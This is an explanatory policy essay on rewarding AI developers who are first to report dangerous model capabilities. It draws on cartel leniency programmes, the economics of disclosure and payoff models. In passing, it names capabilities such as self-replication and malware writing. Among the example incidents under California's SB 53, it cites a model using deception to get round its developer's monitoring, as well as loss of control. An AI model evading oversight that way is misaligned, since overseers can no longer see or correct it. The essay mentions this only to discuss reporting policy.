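# Rewarding the first AI developer to report a dangerous capability

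## Why would an AI developer keep a dangerous capability to itself?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of what these models can do is dangerous, meaning it could cause severe harm if misused or left uncontrolled. Examples include finding and exploiting flaws in software and helping to make a biological weapon. The company that trained the model is usually the first to discover a dangerous capability, but if it reports what it found, it may have to slow down while its rivals carry on. One response to this problem is to reward whichever developer reports first.

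### Findings, thresholds and restrictions

Developers look for dangerous capabilities by running evaluations. Testers choose a harm that worries them, break it into the tasks a person would have to complete to cause it, and have the model attempt them. They usually give the model software tools and sometimes extra training, because they want to learn what it can do at its best. Then they assess how much the model adds to what people could already do without it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that much of the later discussion draws on, gives examples of what evaluations might find. These include evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, write malware, copy itself, or explain how to acquire or synthesise a pandemic pathogen. A capability finding is a developer's evidence that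 its model has a dangerous capability. Making such a finding is not an offence and, if anything, suggests that the testers did their job.

A threshold is the level of capability at which a rule or commitment calls for action, and a triggered restriction is a limit that takes effect when a model is reported to have reached that level. The developer may have to halt a training run, postpone a release, or sell access only to customers it has vetted. Developers wrote many of the existing thresholds themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and that companies have since published their own safety frameworks. The paper also notes that the Seoul commitments, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 all call for assessments of severe risk but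 leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts disagree about which methods are best. A developer therefore has considerable room to decide what to test, how thoroughly to test it, and how to interpret a borderline result.

### What a report costs the reporter

A developer whose newest model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold a few weeks before release has financial and competitive reasons not to report it. Reporting would delay the release and the revenue that was going to pay for chips and staff. Customers could buy a competitor's model in the meantime. The developer's lead would also shrink for as long as any resulting restriction delayed only its own work. For example, a developer that is two months ahead and stops for three months resumes a month behind.

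Kolt and colleagues also cite damage to reputation and greater exposure to lawsuits, and worry that competitors will exploit commercially sensitive material in a report, such as the description of a new capability. Even a report with no technical detail helps a rival, because it shows that someone with similar hardware and methods has reached the capability. A rival that was unsure whether the capability was within reach can then spend on it with more confidence, while the laboratory that reported it is making no progress.

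The disadvantages of reporting are hard to accept because they fall on one firm. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework able to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could step back alone under "intense competitive pressure". This is a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all laboratories slow down together, but each loses by slowing alone. The petition concerns the pace of development in general, but a developer also slows alone if it reports a dangerous capability and is the only one restricted as a result. Developers do sometimes disclose such capabilities, as Anthropic did in April 2026 and OpenAI did in July, so the disadvantages evidently don't always deter them.

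### What silence costs everyone else

Frontier developers work in similar ways, so when one model acquires a dangerous capability, others will probably acquire it soon. A rival that doesn't know about the capability has no particular reason to test for it, guard its model against theft, or add safeguards before release. Kolt and colleagues expect that a developer might well revise its own safety rules after hearing of a new capability elsewhere.

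Governments also lose time when a developer keeps a finding to itself. With early word of a new cyber or biological capability, national security specialists could ask for further evaluations or propose new rules. Otherwise, they may not find out until the model is on sale or somebody has used the capability. Kolt and colleagues point to a mild case of officials being late, when early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most current AI products. Public records do not fill this gap. The AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covers harms that have already happened, and a capability finding is most useful before any harm occurs.

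As a remedy, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report to government and, in part, to one another. Government bodies would receive the most information, including details of training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, including dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to contribute reports to see anyone else's. Reports that went to competitors could omit the reporter's name. Developers might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. If a legislature made reporting compulsory, they would add protection from liability arising from the reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

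Such a scheme would reduce the reputational and legal risks of reporting, but it would do much less to offset the loss of competitive advantage. Access to other developers' reports is worth least to the leading company because it has the least to learn from them, yet that company is also the most likely to make a new finding first. A developer also gains nothing under this scheme by reporting early rather than late.

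### The incentive not to look

Kolt and colleagues also briefly mention that legally requiring developers to disclose safety tests may deter some of them from testing rigorously. Economists have studied this effect for about forty years, with drugs, cars and houses in mind.

Under strong assumptions, sellers will disclose the quality of their products without being required to, a result economists call unraveling. As Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, the seller of the best product discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down, until only the worst seller stays silent and buyers infer from the silence that its product is the worst. One of the assumptions is that sellers already know the quality of what they sell. An AI developer may not have tested for a dangerous capability,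 so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether it tested and found nothing, tested and found something, or never tested.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies sellers who choose whether to test their products. According to Dranove and Jin, it shows that mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information. For example, a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings. Dranove and Jin associate this finding with costly testing, but two other papers on the subject say testing is free in the model. The free version is more troubling because a seller that turns down a free test isn't saving money, so it must be avoiding what the test would show.

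Some made-up figures show how a duty to report can discourage an AI developer from testing its model. Suppose the developer gains 10 from a clean result and loses 40 if a bad result triggers a restriction, and there is a one-in-four chance that the model is over the threshold. Suppose too that untested models are never restricted. If the developer must report whatever it finds, testing brings it an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, so it does better not to test, even if the test is free. If it may hide a bad result, testing brings it an average of 7.5.

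*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest comparison of the two rules. In its model, each firm sells a product that does some amount of harm, *h*, to its buyers. The firm does not know *h* at first but can learn it at a cost that varies between firms and that outsiders cannot see. Buyers know only how *h* is distributed. The more harm they expect, the less they will pay, so the firm's profit π(*h*) falls as *h* rises.

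Under mandatory disclosure, silence can mean only that the firm has not tested, and buyers assume the average harm, E(*h*). The value of a test to the firm is then

E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*)),

its average profit when buyers know the truth, less its profit when they assume the average. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad news keeps quiet and hides among the firms that know nothing. Buyers allow for this and assume a higher harm, E(*h*|N), for any firm that does not disclose. That figure is a weighted average of two groups, the firms that never tested and the firms that tested and are hiding the result. A firm speaks only when its own *h* is lower, and the value of a test becomes

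∫ [π(*h*) − π(E(*h*|N))] *f*(*h*) d*h*, for *h* from 0 to E(*h*|N),

where *f* is the probability density of *h*. This is the extra profit from good news, with nothing to subtract for bad news. Polinsky and Shavell show that it exceeds the value under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons: a firm that tests can bury a bad result, and a firm that does not test suffers from the suspicion that it is burying one. More firms therefore test when the law lets them keep quiet.

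Whether society gains is less clear. Mandatory disclosure tells buyers about every known risk, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so publish more good news. Either rule can be better for society, and the paper gives no simple condition for telling which. The conclusion stands if firms pay for harm only when they were careless. If they pay for all harm, careless or not, the two rules are equivalent, because buyers who expect full compensation no longer mind the risk.

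Several of these assumptions fit AI badly, mostly in ways that make matters worse. In the model, harm falls on customers, who respond by buying less. But the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may not be the developer's customers, so a developer with bad news mainly has to fear the restriction it would trigger. A firm in the model can also adjust its price to what it learns, so testing always has some value to it, even under mandatory disclosure, but a developer can't get around a ban on release by cutting its price. Finally, Polinsky and Shavell give each firm a different product so that one firm's disclosure won't bear on another's product, although among frontier developers it clearly does.

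The argument for letting firms stay silent about unfavourable results is that they then test more, and society benefits from the favourable results they publish. This argument fits dangerous capabilities poorly, because rivals and governments need the unfavourable results.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) comes closer to this situation. It considers a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If repairs are possible only once the bad news is known, a duty to disclose discourages the owners with the most reason to suspect trouble from hiring a surveyor, because they would rather pass for owners of sound houses. Yet in the basic version of the model, a right to silence is even worse, since the bad news never reaches the buyer, who could act on it. Silence does better if the seller can make repairs before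 the sale. A developer that quietly adds safeguards to its own model is in roughly that position, though its rivals' models remain unchanged.

Tougher enforcement does not solve the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some concealment. A government could instead dictate the tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if it could do that perfectly, it should also require disclosure. In practice such rules leave gaps. For example, American regulations require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. The gaps would presumably be larger for AI, because its testing methods are unsettled.

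A developer can also run a weak test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who choose their own test in private and may hide the result. On average, such a seller gains nothing from distinguishing finely among good results, so it tends to choose a simple pass-or-fail test, and it sets the pass mark too low. A regulator can improve on this by imposing a minimum standard. The AI counterpart would be a safety evaluation that almost any model could pass.

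### Making it worth something to be first

Under the proposal, an authority would give developers something to gain by reporting, and the first to report would gain the most. Antitrust authorities do something similar when they spare the first cartel member to confess from penalties that the others still face. If the imaginary developer with 40 to lose had a duty to report and could count on a reward worth 10, it would break even on the test. Without any duty, the reward would have to exceed 40, because the developer would lose nothing by staying silent. The reward could take four forms: equal restrictions, which apply the limits that follow from a report to the reporter's rivals as well; priority credit, which is official or public recognition of who reported first; extra time to meet the requirements that the report sets off; and regulatory relief, such as faster review or reduced liability.

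## How does antitrust law make it pay to confess first?

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Usually only the people who made the agreement can prove it, and they all profit from keeping quiet. A leniency programme lets one member escape punishment in return for evidence against the rest. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects figures from competition authorities, reports that 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its database have leniency programmes.

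### The United States: one winner

The US Department of Justice began offering leniency in 1978 and typically received about one application a year. According to Shearman & Sterling's *A Decline in Fines at the DOJ*, the department rewrote the programme in 1993. The new version made amnesty automatic for the first successful applicant if no investigation was under way, made it possible even after one had begun, and protected the applicant's cooperating employees from prosecution. In 2001 Scott Hammond, who directed the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said applications had risen more than tenfold since the 1993 changes.

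The Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* (1993), since rescinded, set six conditions for a firm that came forward before an investigation. The current version, which the department's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) dates to March 2024, appears in *7-3.000*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors. It also sets six conditions for reporting before an investigation, a route known as Type A. The department must not have heard of the cartel from anyone else. The firm must report promptly once it discovers the offence, confess fully as a company, and cooperate throughout. It must do its best to compensate victims and improve its compliance programme. It must not have coerced others into the cartel or clearly been its leader or originator.

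A firm that meets these conditions faces no criminal charges, and neither do its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. Protecting individuals is a large part of the offer, because the department typically seeks prison terms for people convicted of antitrust crimes.

A firm that cannot meet the Type A conditions, for instance because an investigation has already begun, may still qualify under Type B. It must be the first to qualify, and the department must not yet have evidence likely to convict it. The department must also decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, given the firm's role and criminal history. Under Type B, the department can choose whether to protect the firm's staff.

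Only one firm per conspiracy can win immunity. *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) points out that American prosecutors have also reduced fines for latecomers through plea deals. A firm that takes such a deal still pleads guilty and pays a fine, and its executives may go to prison.

Because being first matters so much, the department lets an applicant hold its place in line with a marker before it has assembled the evidence. To get one, the applicant, usually through a lawyer, gives its name, reports that it has found some indication of a criminal antitrust violation, and describes the general nature of the conduct. It must also identify the industry or product precisely enough for officials to check whether the place is still free. While one firm holds the marker, no other firm can get one for the same conspiracy. The holder "perfects" the marker by supplying enough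 information to earn a conditional leniency letter, and it loses its place if the marker lapses before then. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any trials are over.

The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* announced the duty to report promptly in 2022, along with a duty to take steps against reoffending. In March 2026, the department adopted a single self-disclosure policy for its other divisions but left antitrust leniency separate, according to Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026).

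### The European Union: a ladder

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fines companies but does not imprison anyone. Its first leniency notice, in 1996, let officials decide how much to reduce the first applicant's fine and barred instigators from full immunity. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to report before an investigation, including ringleaders that had not coerced others. Gärtner and Zhou describe both versions and note that a firm could apply long after its cartel had collapsed if nobody else had exposed it.

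The Commission revised the notice again in 2006. Under the revised notice, immunity goes to the first firm whose evidence allows the Commission to carry out a targeted inspection or prove the infringement. A firm can still get immunity after a raid if no other firm has secured it and the Commission lacks enough evidence of its own. Later firms get reduced fines if they add significantly to the evidence the Commission already has: 30 to 50% off for the first of them, 20 to 30% for the next, and up to 20% for the rest.

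A firm seeking immunity can ask for a marker by giving its name, the other participants, the products and territories affected, and the approximate duration and nature of the cartel. It must also say where else it has applied or may apply, and explain why it needs a marker. Officials set a deadline for submitting the evidence case by case. If the firm meets it, they treat the evidence as having arrived on the day they granted the marker.

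### Why being second is the thing to fear

Suppose that two cartel members each face a fine of 100, and that the authority has a 20% chance of catching them if both stay silent. Continued collusion is worth 40 to each. A lone confessor pays nothing and its partner pays 100. If both run to the authority, each has an even chance of arriving first. Each firm can then expect the following:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
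|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays silent** | 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −100 |
| **Firm confesses** | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50 |

Let *p* be the firm's estimate of the chance that its partner will stay silent. Silence is worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 100. Confession is worth −50(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 50. Silence is therefore better only when

120*p* − 100 > 50*p* − 50, which gives *p* > 5/7, or about 71%.

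Immunity alone gives neither firm a reason to confess here. A lone confessor gets 0, while two silent firms get 20 each, so partners who trusted each other completely would never confess. They confess for fear of the penalty of 100 for staying silent while the other firm confesses, which exists only because both have broken the law. If the authority let the second firm off as well, neither would have a reason to confess, because silence would be worth 20*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other firm stays silent, and confession would be worth 0.

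A partial discount for the second firm also weakens the race to confess. Suppose a firm that loses the race can still get half off its fine, the most the European notice allows. Silence is then worth 70*p* − 50 and confession 25*p* − 25, so a firm needs to be only about 56% sure that its partner will stay silent before silence is the better choice. However, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) shows that a discount for the second confessor is valuable when the first one's evidence might not be enough to convict the other. An authority that needs corroboration therefore has to give up some of the pressure to confess first.

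The example has two stable outcomes, one in which both firms confess and one in which both stay silent, and the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. *Corporate Leniency in a Dynamic World* (Gärtner, 2013) addresses this by letting the risk of detection drift over time. In the example, once that risk passes 40%, each firm does better to confess whatever its partner does, because even joint silence has a negative expected value. Suppose the risk is 35%, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40% next month. If it does, both firms will race to confess and each can expect −50. If it doesn't, joint silence is worth 5. Waiting a month is therefore worth 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 5 = −6, which is worse than the 0 a firm gets by confessing today, ahead of its partner.

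The partner can make the same calculation, so the race to confess now starts at 35%. A firm at 30% then has to worry about the risk reaching 35%, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of risk. Gärtner proves that when time and risk move in small enough steps, this reasoning can make immediate confession the only equilibrium, even if detection is far off. In his model, how harshly latecomers are treated relative to the first firm may matter more than how generous the amnesty is.

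### The race in the laboratory

*Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) directly tested the effect of reporting order. The experiment paired 288 students from Harvard and nearby universities and gave each pair the chance to commit a profitable "act" together. If both agreed, each had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it. The full fine was 900 tokens. If neither reported, each had a 40% chance of paying it, but if only one did, the silent partner's chance rose to 90%. The first to report paid 300 tokens under strong leniency and 420 under mild leniency. A third group received no discount, and the second person to report paid the full fine in every group.

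Strong leniency makes reporting the better choice whatever the partner does. Under mild leniency, silence is better if the partner also stays silent, because each can then expect to lose 360, less than the 420 a lone reporter pays. The mild version has the same structure as the cartel example and happens to have the same tipping point, so silence is the better choice only for someone more than 71% sure that the partner will stay silent. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether fear of being second is enough to make people report.

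Most participants who had committed the act reported it when offered leniency. The share was 90% under strong leniency and 76% under mild leniency, compared with 6% under no leniency. Decisions were also faster with leniency, averaging 3.5 seconds under strong and 5 under mild, compared with 16 under none. The authority caught 99% of offenders under strong leniency, 96% under mild and 53% under none. Average fines were highest under mild leniency, at 638 tokens, because nearly as many people were caught as under strong leniency and the first reporter paid more.

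Leniency was less effective at stopping people from committing the act. Strong leniency deterred only 47% of acts whose benefit was smaller than the expected fine, and mild leniency 31%, although in theory nobody should commit such an act. Landeo and Spier suspect that some participants overestimated their chances of being first to report, and so expected a lower fine than they were likely to pay.

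These students faced very different conditions from members of a real cartel, who may have dealt with one another for years. The students played anonymously and only once for money, earned about $32 on average from the game, and knew the exact odds of being caught. Experiments with repeated play have given more mixed results. In work by Bigoni and colleagues that Landeo and Spier discuss, leniency reduced the number of cartels that formed but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to competitive levels only when the whistleblower received a reward rather than just a reduced fine.

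### What real cartels did

Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret because nobody can count undetected cartels. If an authority uncovers more cartels after offering leniency, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be more to find. If it uncovers fewer, firms may have stopped colluding or learned to hide it.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how the number of cartel discoveries should change over time if detection and deterrence improved. Better detection should bring a burst of discoveries as existing cartels come to light. Stronger deterrence should then reduce discoveries, because fewer new cartels form. Miller compared these predictions with every indictment and information report (a formal charge without a grand jury) that American prosecutors issued in cartel cases over a 20-year period spanning the 1993 reform.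 The results were consistent with both effects. However, this conclusion is inferred from the timing of discoveries and depends on the model being roughly right about the cartels that nobody found.

The European reforms allow a comparison between a discretionary reward and a guaranteed one. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined Commission decisions covering 127 cartels between 1996 and 2014. Under the 1996 notice, a member applied before the investigation began in 24% of detected cartels. After the Commission guaranteed immunity in 2002, that share nearly tripled. An earlier study by De, which Zhou cites, found no significant effect from the same reform. A large response is still plausible, because a firm takes a risk when it confesses without knowing how large its discount will be.

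In a 2016 study of EU cartel cases from 1996 to 2014, the economist Catarina Marvão found that firms that reported first received generous fine reductions, as the leniency notices provided for. But repeat offenders also received larger reductions than other firms, which suggests that companies may learn to use the programme to their advantage. In later work, Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo warned of "leniency inflation", in which so many members of the same cartel obtain reductions that none has much reason to hurry to report.

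Firms in European cartels have often been slow to confess, although American and European officials have long described a race to their door. Gärtner and Zhou collected 78 cartels in which a member had applied to the Commission. In more than three quarters, the first application arrived after the cartel had collapsed, and in nearly 40% it arrived at least a year after. More than half of the first applicants came forward after the Commission had raided a member's offices, when officials already knew about the cartel. Zhou found that later applicants were slow too, with a median gap of 16 weeks between one application and the next in the same cartel.

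The American programme may be no faster. Zhou cites an estimate by Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall that 80 to 90% of US leniency applications come after an investigation has begun. Such confessions help prosecutors win cases but do little to uncover unsuspected cartels. Gärtner and Zhou also say that officials have a motive to exaggerate how quickly firms confess, because leniency works better when firms fear that their partners are about to apply.

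The theory doesn't easily explain these delays, because in it firms confess at once or not at all. One explanation is that the risk of detection can rise suddenly. A cartel that feels safe one day may learn the next that investigators have raided one of its members over a different product, so Gärtner's chain of small steps never starts. Zhou's data fit this account. Where cartels shared members, 44% of the applications came within half a year of a raid in another of their markets, but a raid in a firm's own market did not raise the rate of applications there. The rules also mattered, because a firm whose cartel had ended lost nothing by waiting if its former partners also waited. Gärtner and Zhou estimate that the 2002 reform roughly doubled the rate at which firms applied after their cartel collapsed, but when they checked this against other dates, two arbitrary ones fitted the data better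 than the real one.

French competition lawyers also think fear of the other cartel members matters less than the theory implies. The French authority surveyed more than 60 of them for a study published in January 2026, which LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) summarises. The lawyers ranked the reduction in fines as the strongest reason to apply, closely followed by investigations, raids, the perceived risk of detection and applications to other authorities. They considered mistrust within the cartel only moderately likely to prompt a confession. The survey does not quite separate mistrust from outside pressure, since a raid also gives every member reason to wonder who will confess first. But it does suggest that firms need outside pressure before they act on distrust.

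### Why applications fell

Firms became less willing to confess in the second half of the 2010s. The average number of leniency applications per jurisdiction fell 64%, from 12 in 2015 to 4.4 in 2020, according to a column by OECD staff in PYMNTS. The pandemic caused some of this drop by stopping investigators from raiding offices. Applications fell by 46% in 2020, but they had already fallen in three of the previous four years.

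Applications have partly recovered since. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, after a rise of 58% in one year. They then fell 20% in 2024. Compounding the OECD's annual growth rates puts the 2024 total at about 63% of the 2015 level. These rates exclude the United States, where the Department of Justice does not publish its numbers. JD Supra's *ABA International Cartel Workshop* reports that a senior official there said the 2023 total was the second highest in a decade. In France, applications have grown by an average of 45% a year since 2020, faster than in most countries.

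The OECD lists several possible causes of the decline, some of them benign. A new programme may clear a backlog of old cartels and then have fewer to expose, or earlier cases may have deterred firms from colluding. Authorities may also have come to rely on confessions and cut back on their own investigations, making silence safer. In the two-firm example, if the authority stopped investigating altogether, the confidence a firm needs in its partner would fall from 71% to 56%. Ginsburg and Cheng, in *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases*, add that large fines in many countries reduce the value of immunity in any one of them, and that technology may let firms coordinate prices lawfully without an explicit agreement.

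Claims for damages are the explanation with the most support from practitioners. Immunity cancels the fine, but customers learn from a confession that they were overcharged, and they can sue. In the French survey, 93% of respondents said that this risk still deters firms from applying. Suppose that exposure costs each firm in the two-firm cartel 30 in damages, even if it confesses first. Joint silence is now worth 40 − 0.2 × 130 = 14 to each firm, a lone confessor loses 30, and a firm that stays silent while its partner confesses loses 130. If both confess, each can expect to lose 80. For silence to pay, a firm now needs to be only about 53% confident that its partner will stay silent, down from 71%, so even modest damages remove much of the pressure to confess that immunity creates.

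Legislators have tried to reduce that cost. A successful American applicant can avoid the triple damages that its partners face, as JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Antitrust Leniency FAQs* explains. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied the 2004 law that introduced this benefit. It found little change in the number of applicants, but more of the successful ones reported crimes that prosecutors had not known about. The same law raised criminal penalties, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reduced damages from the effect of the higher penalties. French law already exempts a firm with full immunity from some claims, and 67% of the surveyed lawyers wanted to extend this protection to all cases where victims can recover their losses from the other cartel members. Some objected that a firm could then use a confession to ruin its competitors, who would have to pay its share of the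 damages.

The United States now also pays individuals who report cartels. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* describes a programme under which a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the resulting fine. The Department of Justice paid the first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. A firm can get Type A leniency only if the department has not heard of its cartel from anyone else. A company that delays therefore risks being reported by its own employees as well as its cartel partners, and an employee's tip would leave it with only the less certain protection of Type B.

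## Is there still a race to be first when nobody has done wrong?

Leniency relies on four facts about cartels. The members have broken the law, so the authority has a penalty to forgive. They all know the same secret, they may be caught, and whoever confesses supplies evidence against the rest. None of these facts fully holds for a frontier developer that has found a dangerous capability, but some come much closer than others, and a legislature could supply part of what is missing.

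### What carries over from cartels

Finding a dangerous capability is not an offence, so a developer that finds one gains nothing from an offer of immunity. Hiding the finding can be an offence where the law requires developers to report it, but American law does not quite require this at present. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Goodwin (2025) gives examples that include tampering with a model that results in death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's monitoring. These are all events, and they do not include a worrying test result.

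SB 53 does require developers to disclose some findings through their risk assessments. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill says a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that assessed a risk of that size and left it out would break these rules, but one that found a capability and never assessed what it could lead to probably wouldn't.

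New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A US House bill introduced in June 2026 would go further and require developers to report dangerous capabilities as such, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

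Even if Congress imposes such a duty, leniency would suit it poorly. Each developer hides its own finding, and no agreement links it to the others. Leniency would also let a developer hide a finding for a year and then report it without penalty. Antitrust authorities accept that trade-off because they might otherwise never learn of the cartel, whereas a capability usually becomes known once a model is on sale. A penalty for hiding findings is more useful as a threat to back up the reward.

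A cartel's shared secret is harder to replace. A cartel member knows from the first meeting that any of the others could confess, but a developer doesn't know whether any rival has reached the same capability, or even tested for it. The best reply is that the developer can still guess, because frontier models tend to acquire the same capabilities at around the same time. The accuracy of that guess depends on the gaps between rivals, which are at least partly measurable.

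Outsiders have little chance of finding a dangerous capability before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, tracks public models and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or skip it. METR did have internal access at Anthropic for an assessment published in November 2026. But according to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers.

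The chance of exposure is rising, though. SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The six have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Anybody can also test a model once it is on sale. Staying silent therefore gives a developer some months of secrecy, which may be all it wants if its lead is only a few months long.

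The last premise fails most clearly. A cartel member who confesses also incriminates its partners, but a finding about one company's model proves nothing about another's. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities, and some of the experts interviewed for it complained that a test built for one company's model cannot always be easily adapted for another's. Officials would therefore learn little more from a report than what to look for in other models. A rule imposing equal restrictions on rivals would make up for this, because it wouldn't depend on proof that their models were dangerous too.

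### How large the reward has to be

Suppose that any valid report leads to equal restrictions, which cost each developer *c*. Let *r* be the chance that a rival will soon report the same capability anyway, and *b* the reward for being first. A developer that reports ends up with *b* − *c*. A developer that stays silent still pays *c* if a rival reports, so silence is worth −*rc* on average. Reporting pays when

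*b* − *c* > −*rc*, which gives *b* > (1 − *r*)*c*.

With *c* = 60, the reward must exceed 45 if *r* is 25%, but only 15 if *r* is 75%. The developer already expects to bear part of the cost of the restrictions, because a rival may report, so the reward only has to cover the rest. If the developer is certain that no rival will report, the reward has to cover the whole cost.

The inequality holds only if the restrictions fall equally on all developers. If they fell on the reporter alone, a silent developer would lose nothing when a rival reported, and would probably gain from the rival's delay. The reward would then have to exceed *c* no matter how large *r* was.

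So far *r* has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose that two developers both hold the finding, that the reward is 20 and the restrictions cost 60, and that each must decide before it learns what the other has done. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. One developer's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
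|---|---|---|
| **Developer stays silent** | 0 | −60 |
| **Developer reports** | 20 − 60 = −40 | 0.5 × 20 − 60 = −50 |

Each developer does best by doing what the other does, whether that is staying silent or reporting. The cartel example has the same two stable outcomes, although here nobody has broken a law. So there can be a race to report, but it is weak. A cartel member whose partner confesses saves 50 on average by confessing too, while a developer whose rival reports saves only 10 by reporting too, its half-share of the reward.

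The feebleness shows in how sure the developer has to be. Allowing for the even chance of losing the race, reporting pays when

*b*(1 − *r*/2) > (1 − *r*)*c*.

With these figures, the developer should report only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do so. In the cartel example, a firm should confess if it thinks its rival is more than 29% likely to confess. To lower the developer's threshold to 29%, the authority would have to raise the reward from 20 to 50, which is five sixths of what the restrictions cost. The reward has to be this large because the developer, unlike a cartel member, faces no threat of punishment.

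The model leaves out consequences that only the reporter faces, such as damage to its reputation and exposure to lawsuits, which add directly to the reward it needs. It also leaves out the earnings the reporter gives up by reporting before its rival does. Even a developer that is certain a rival will report next spring has a reason to keep selling until then. The model assumes that the authority can verify the finding and will pay what it promised. It also assumes that the developer doesn't care about the harm its AI might do, but a developer that worries about the harm would accept a smaller reward.

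A duty to report changes the sum. If a silent developer has a chance *q* of paying a fine *F* for hiding its finding, and the first, simpler inequality applies, the condition becomes

*b* > (1 − *r*)*c* − *qF*.

When *r* is 25%, a fine of 100 that a developer has a one-in-five chance of paying lowers the necessary reward from 45 to 25. At the same odds, a fine above 225 would remove the need for any reward. But a heavier fine for hiding a dangerous capability also gives developers more reason not to test for one, so there is a case against relying on the fine alone.

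### How soon a rival catches up

To report soon, a rival must reach the capability, test for it, recognise it and choose to report it. There is little public evidence about any of these steps except the first.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 other models led, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

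That figure makes the field look closer than it is, because Epoch counts a change of leader even when a company's new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. But Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some rivals with lower scores were practically level with the leader.

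Models outside this leading group are further back. Epoch AI finds that the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A developer that cannot report to the same authority does not count towards *r*, even if its models are close behind.

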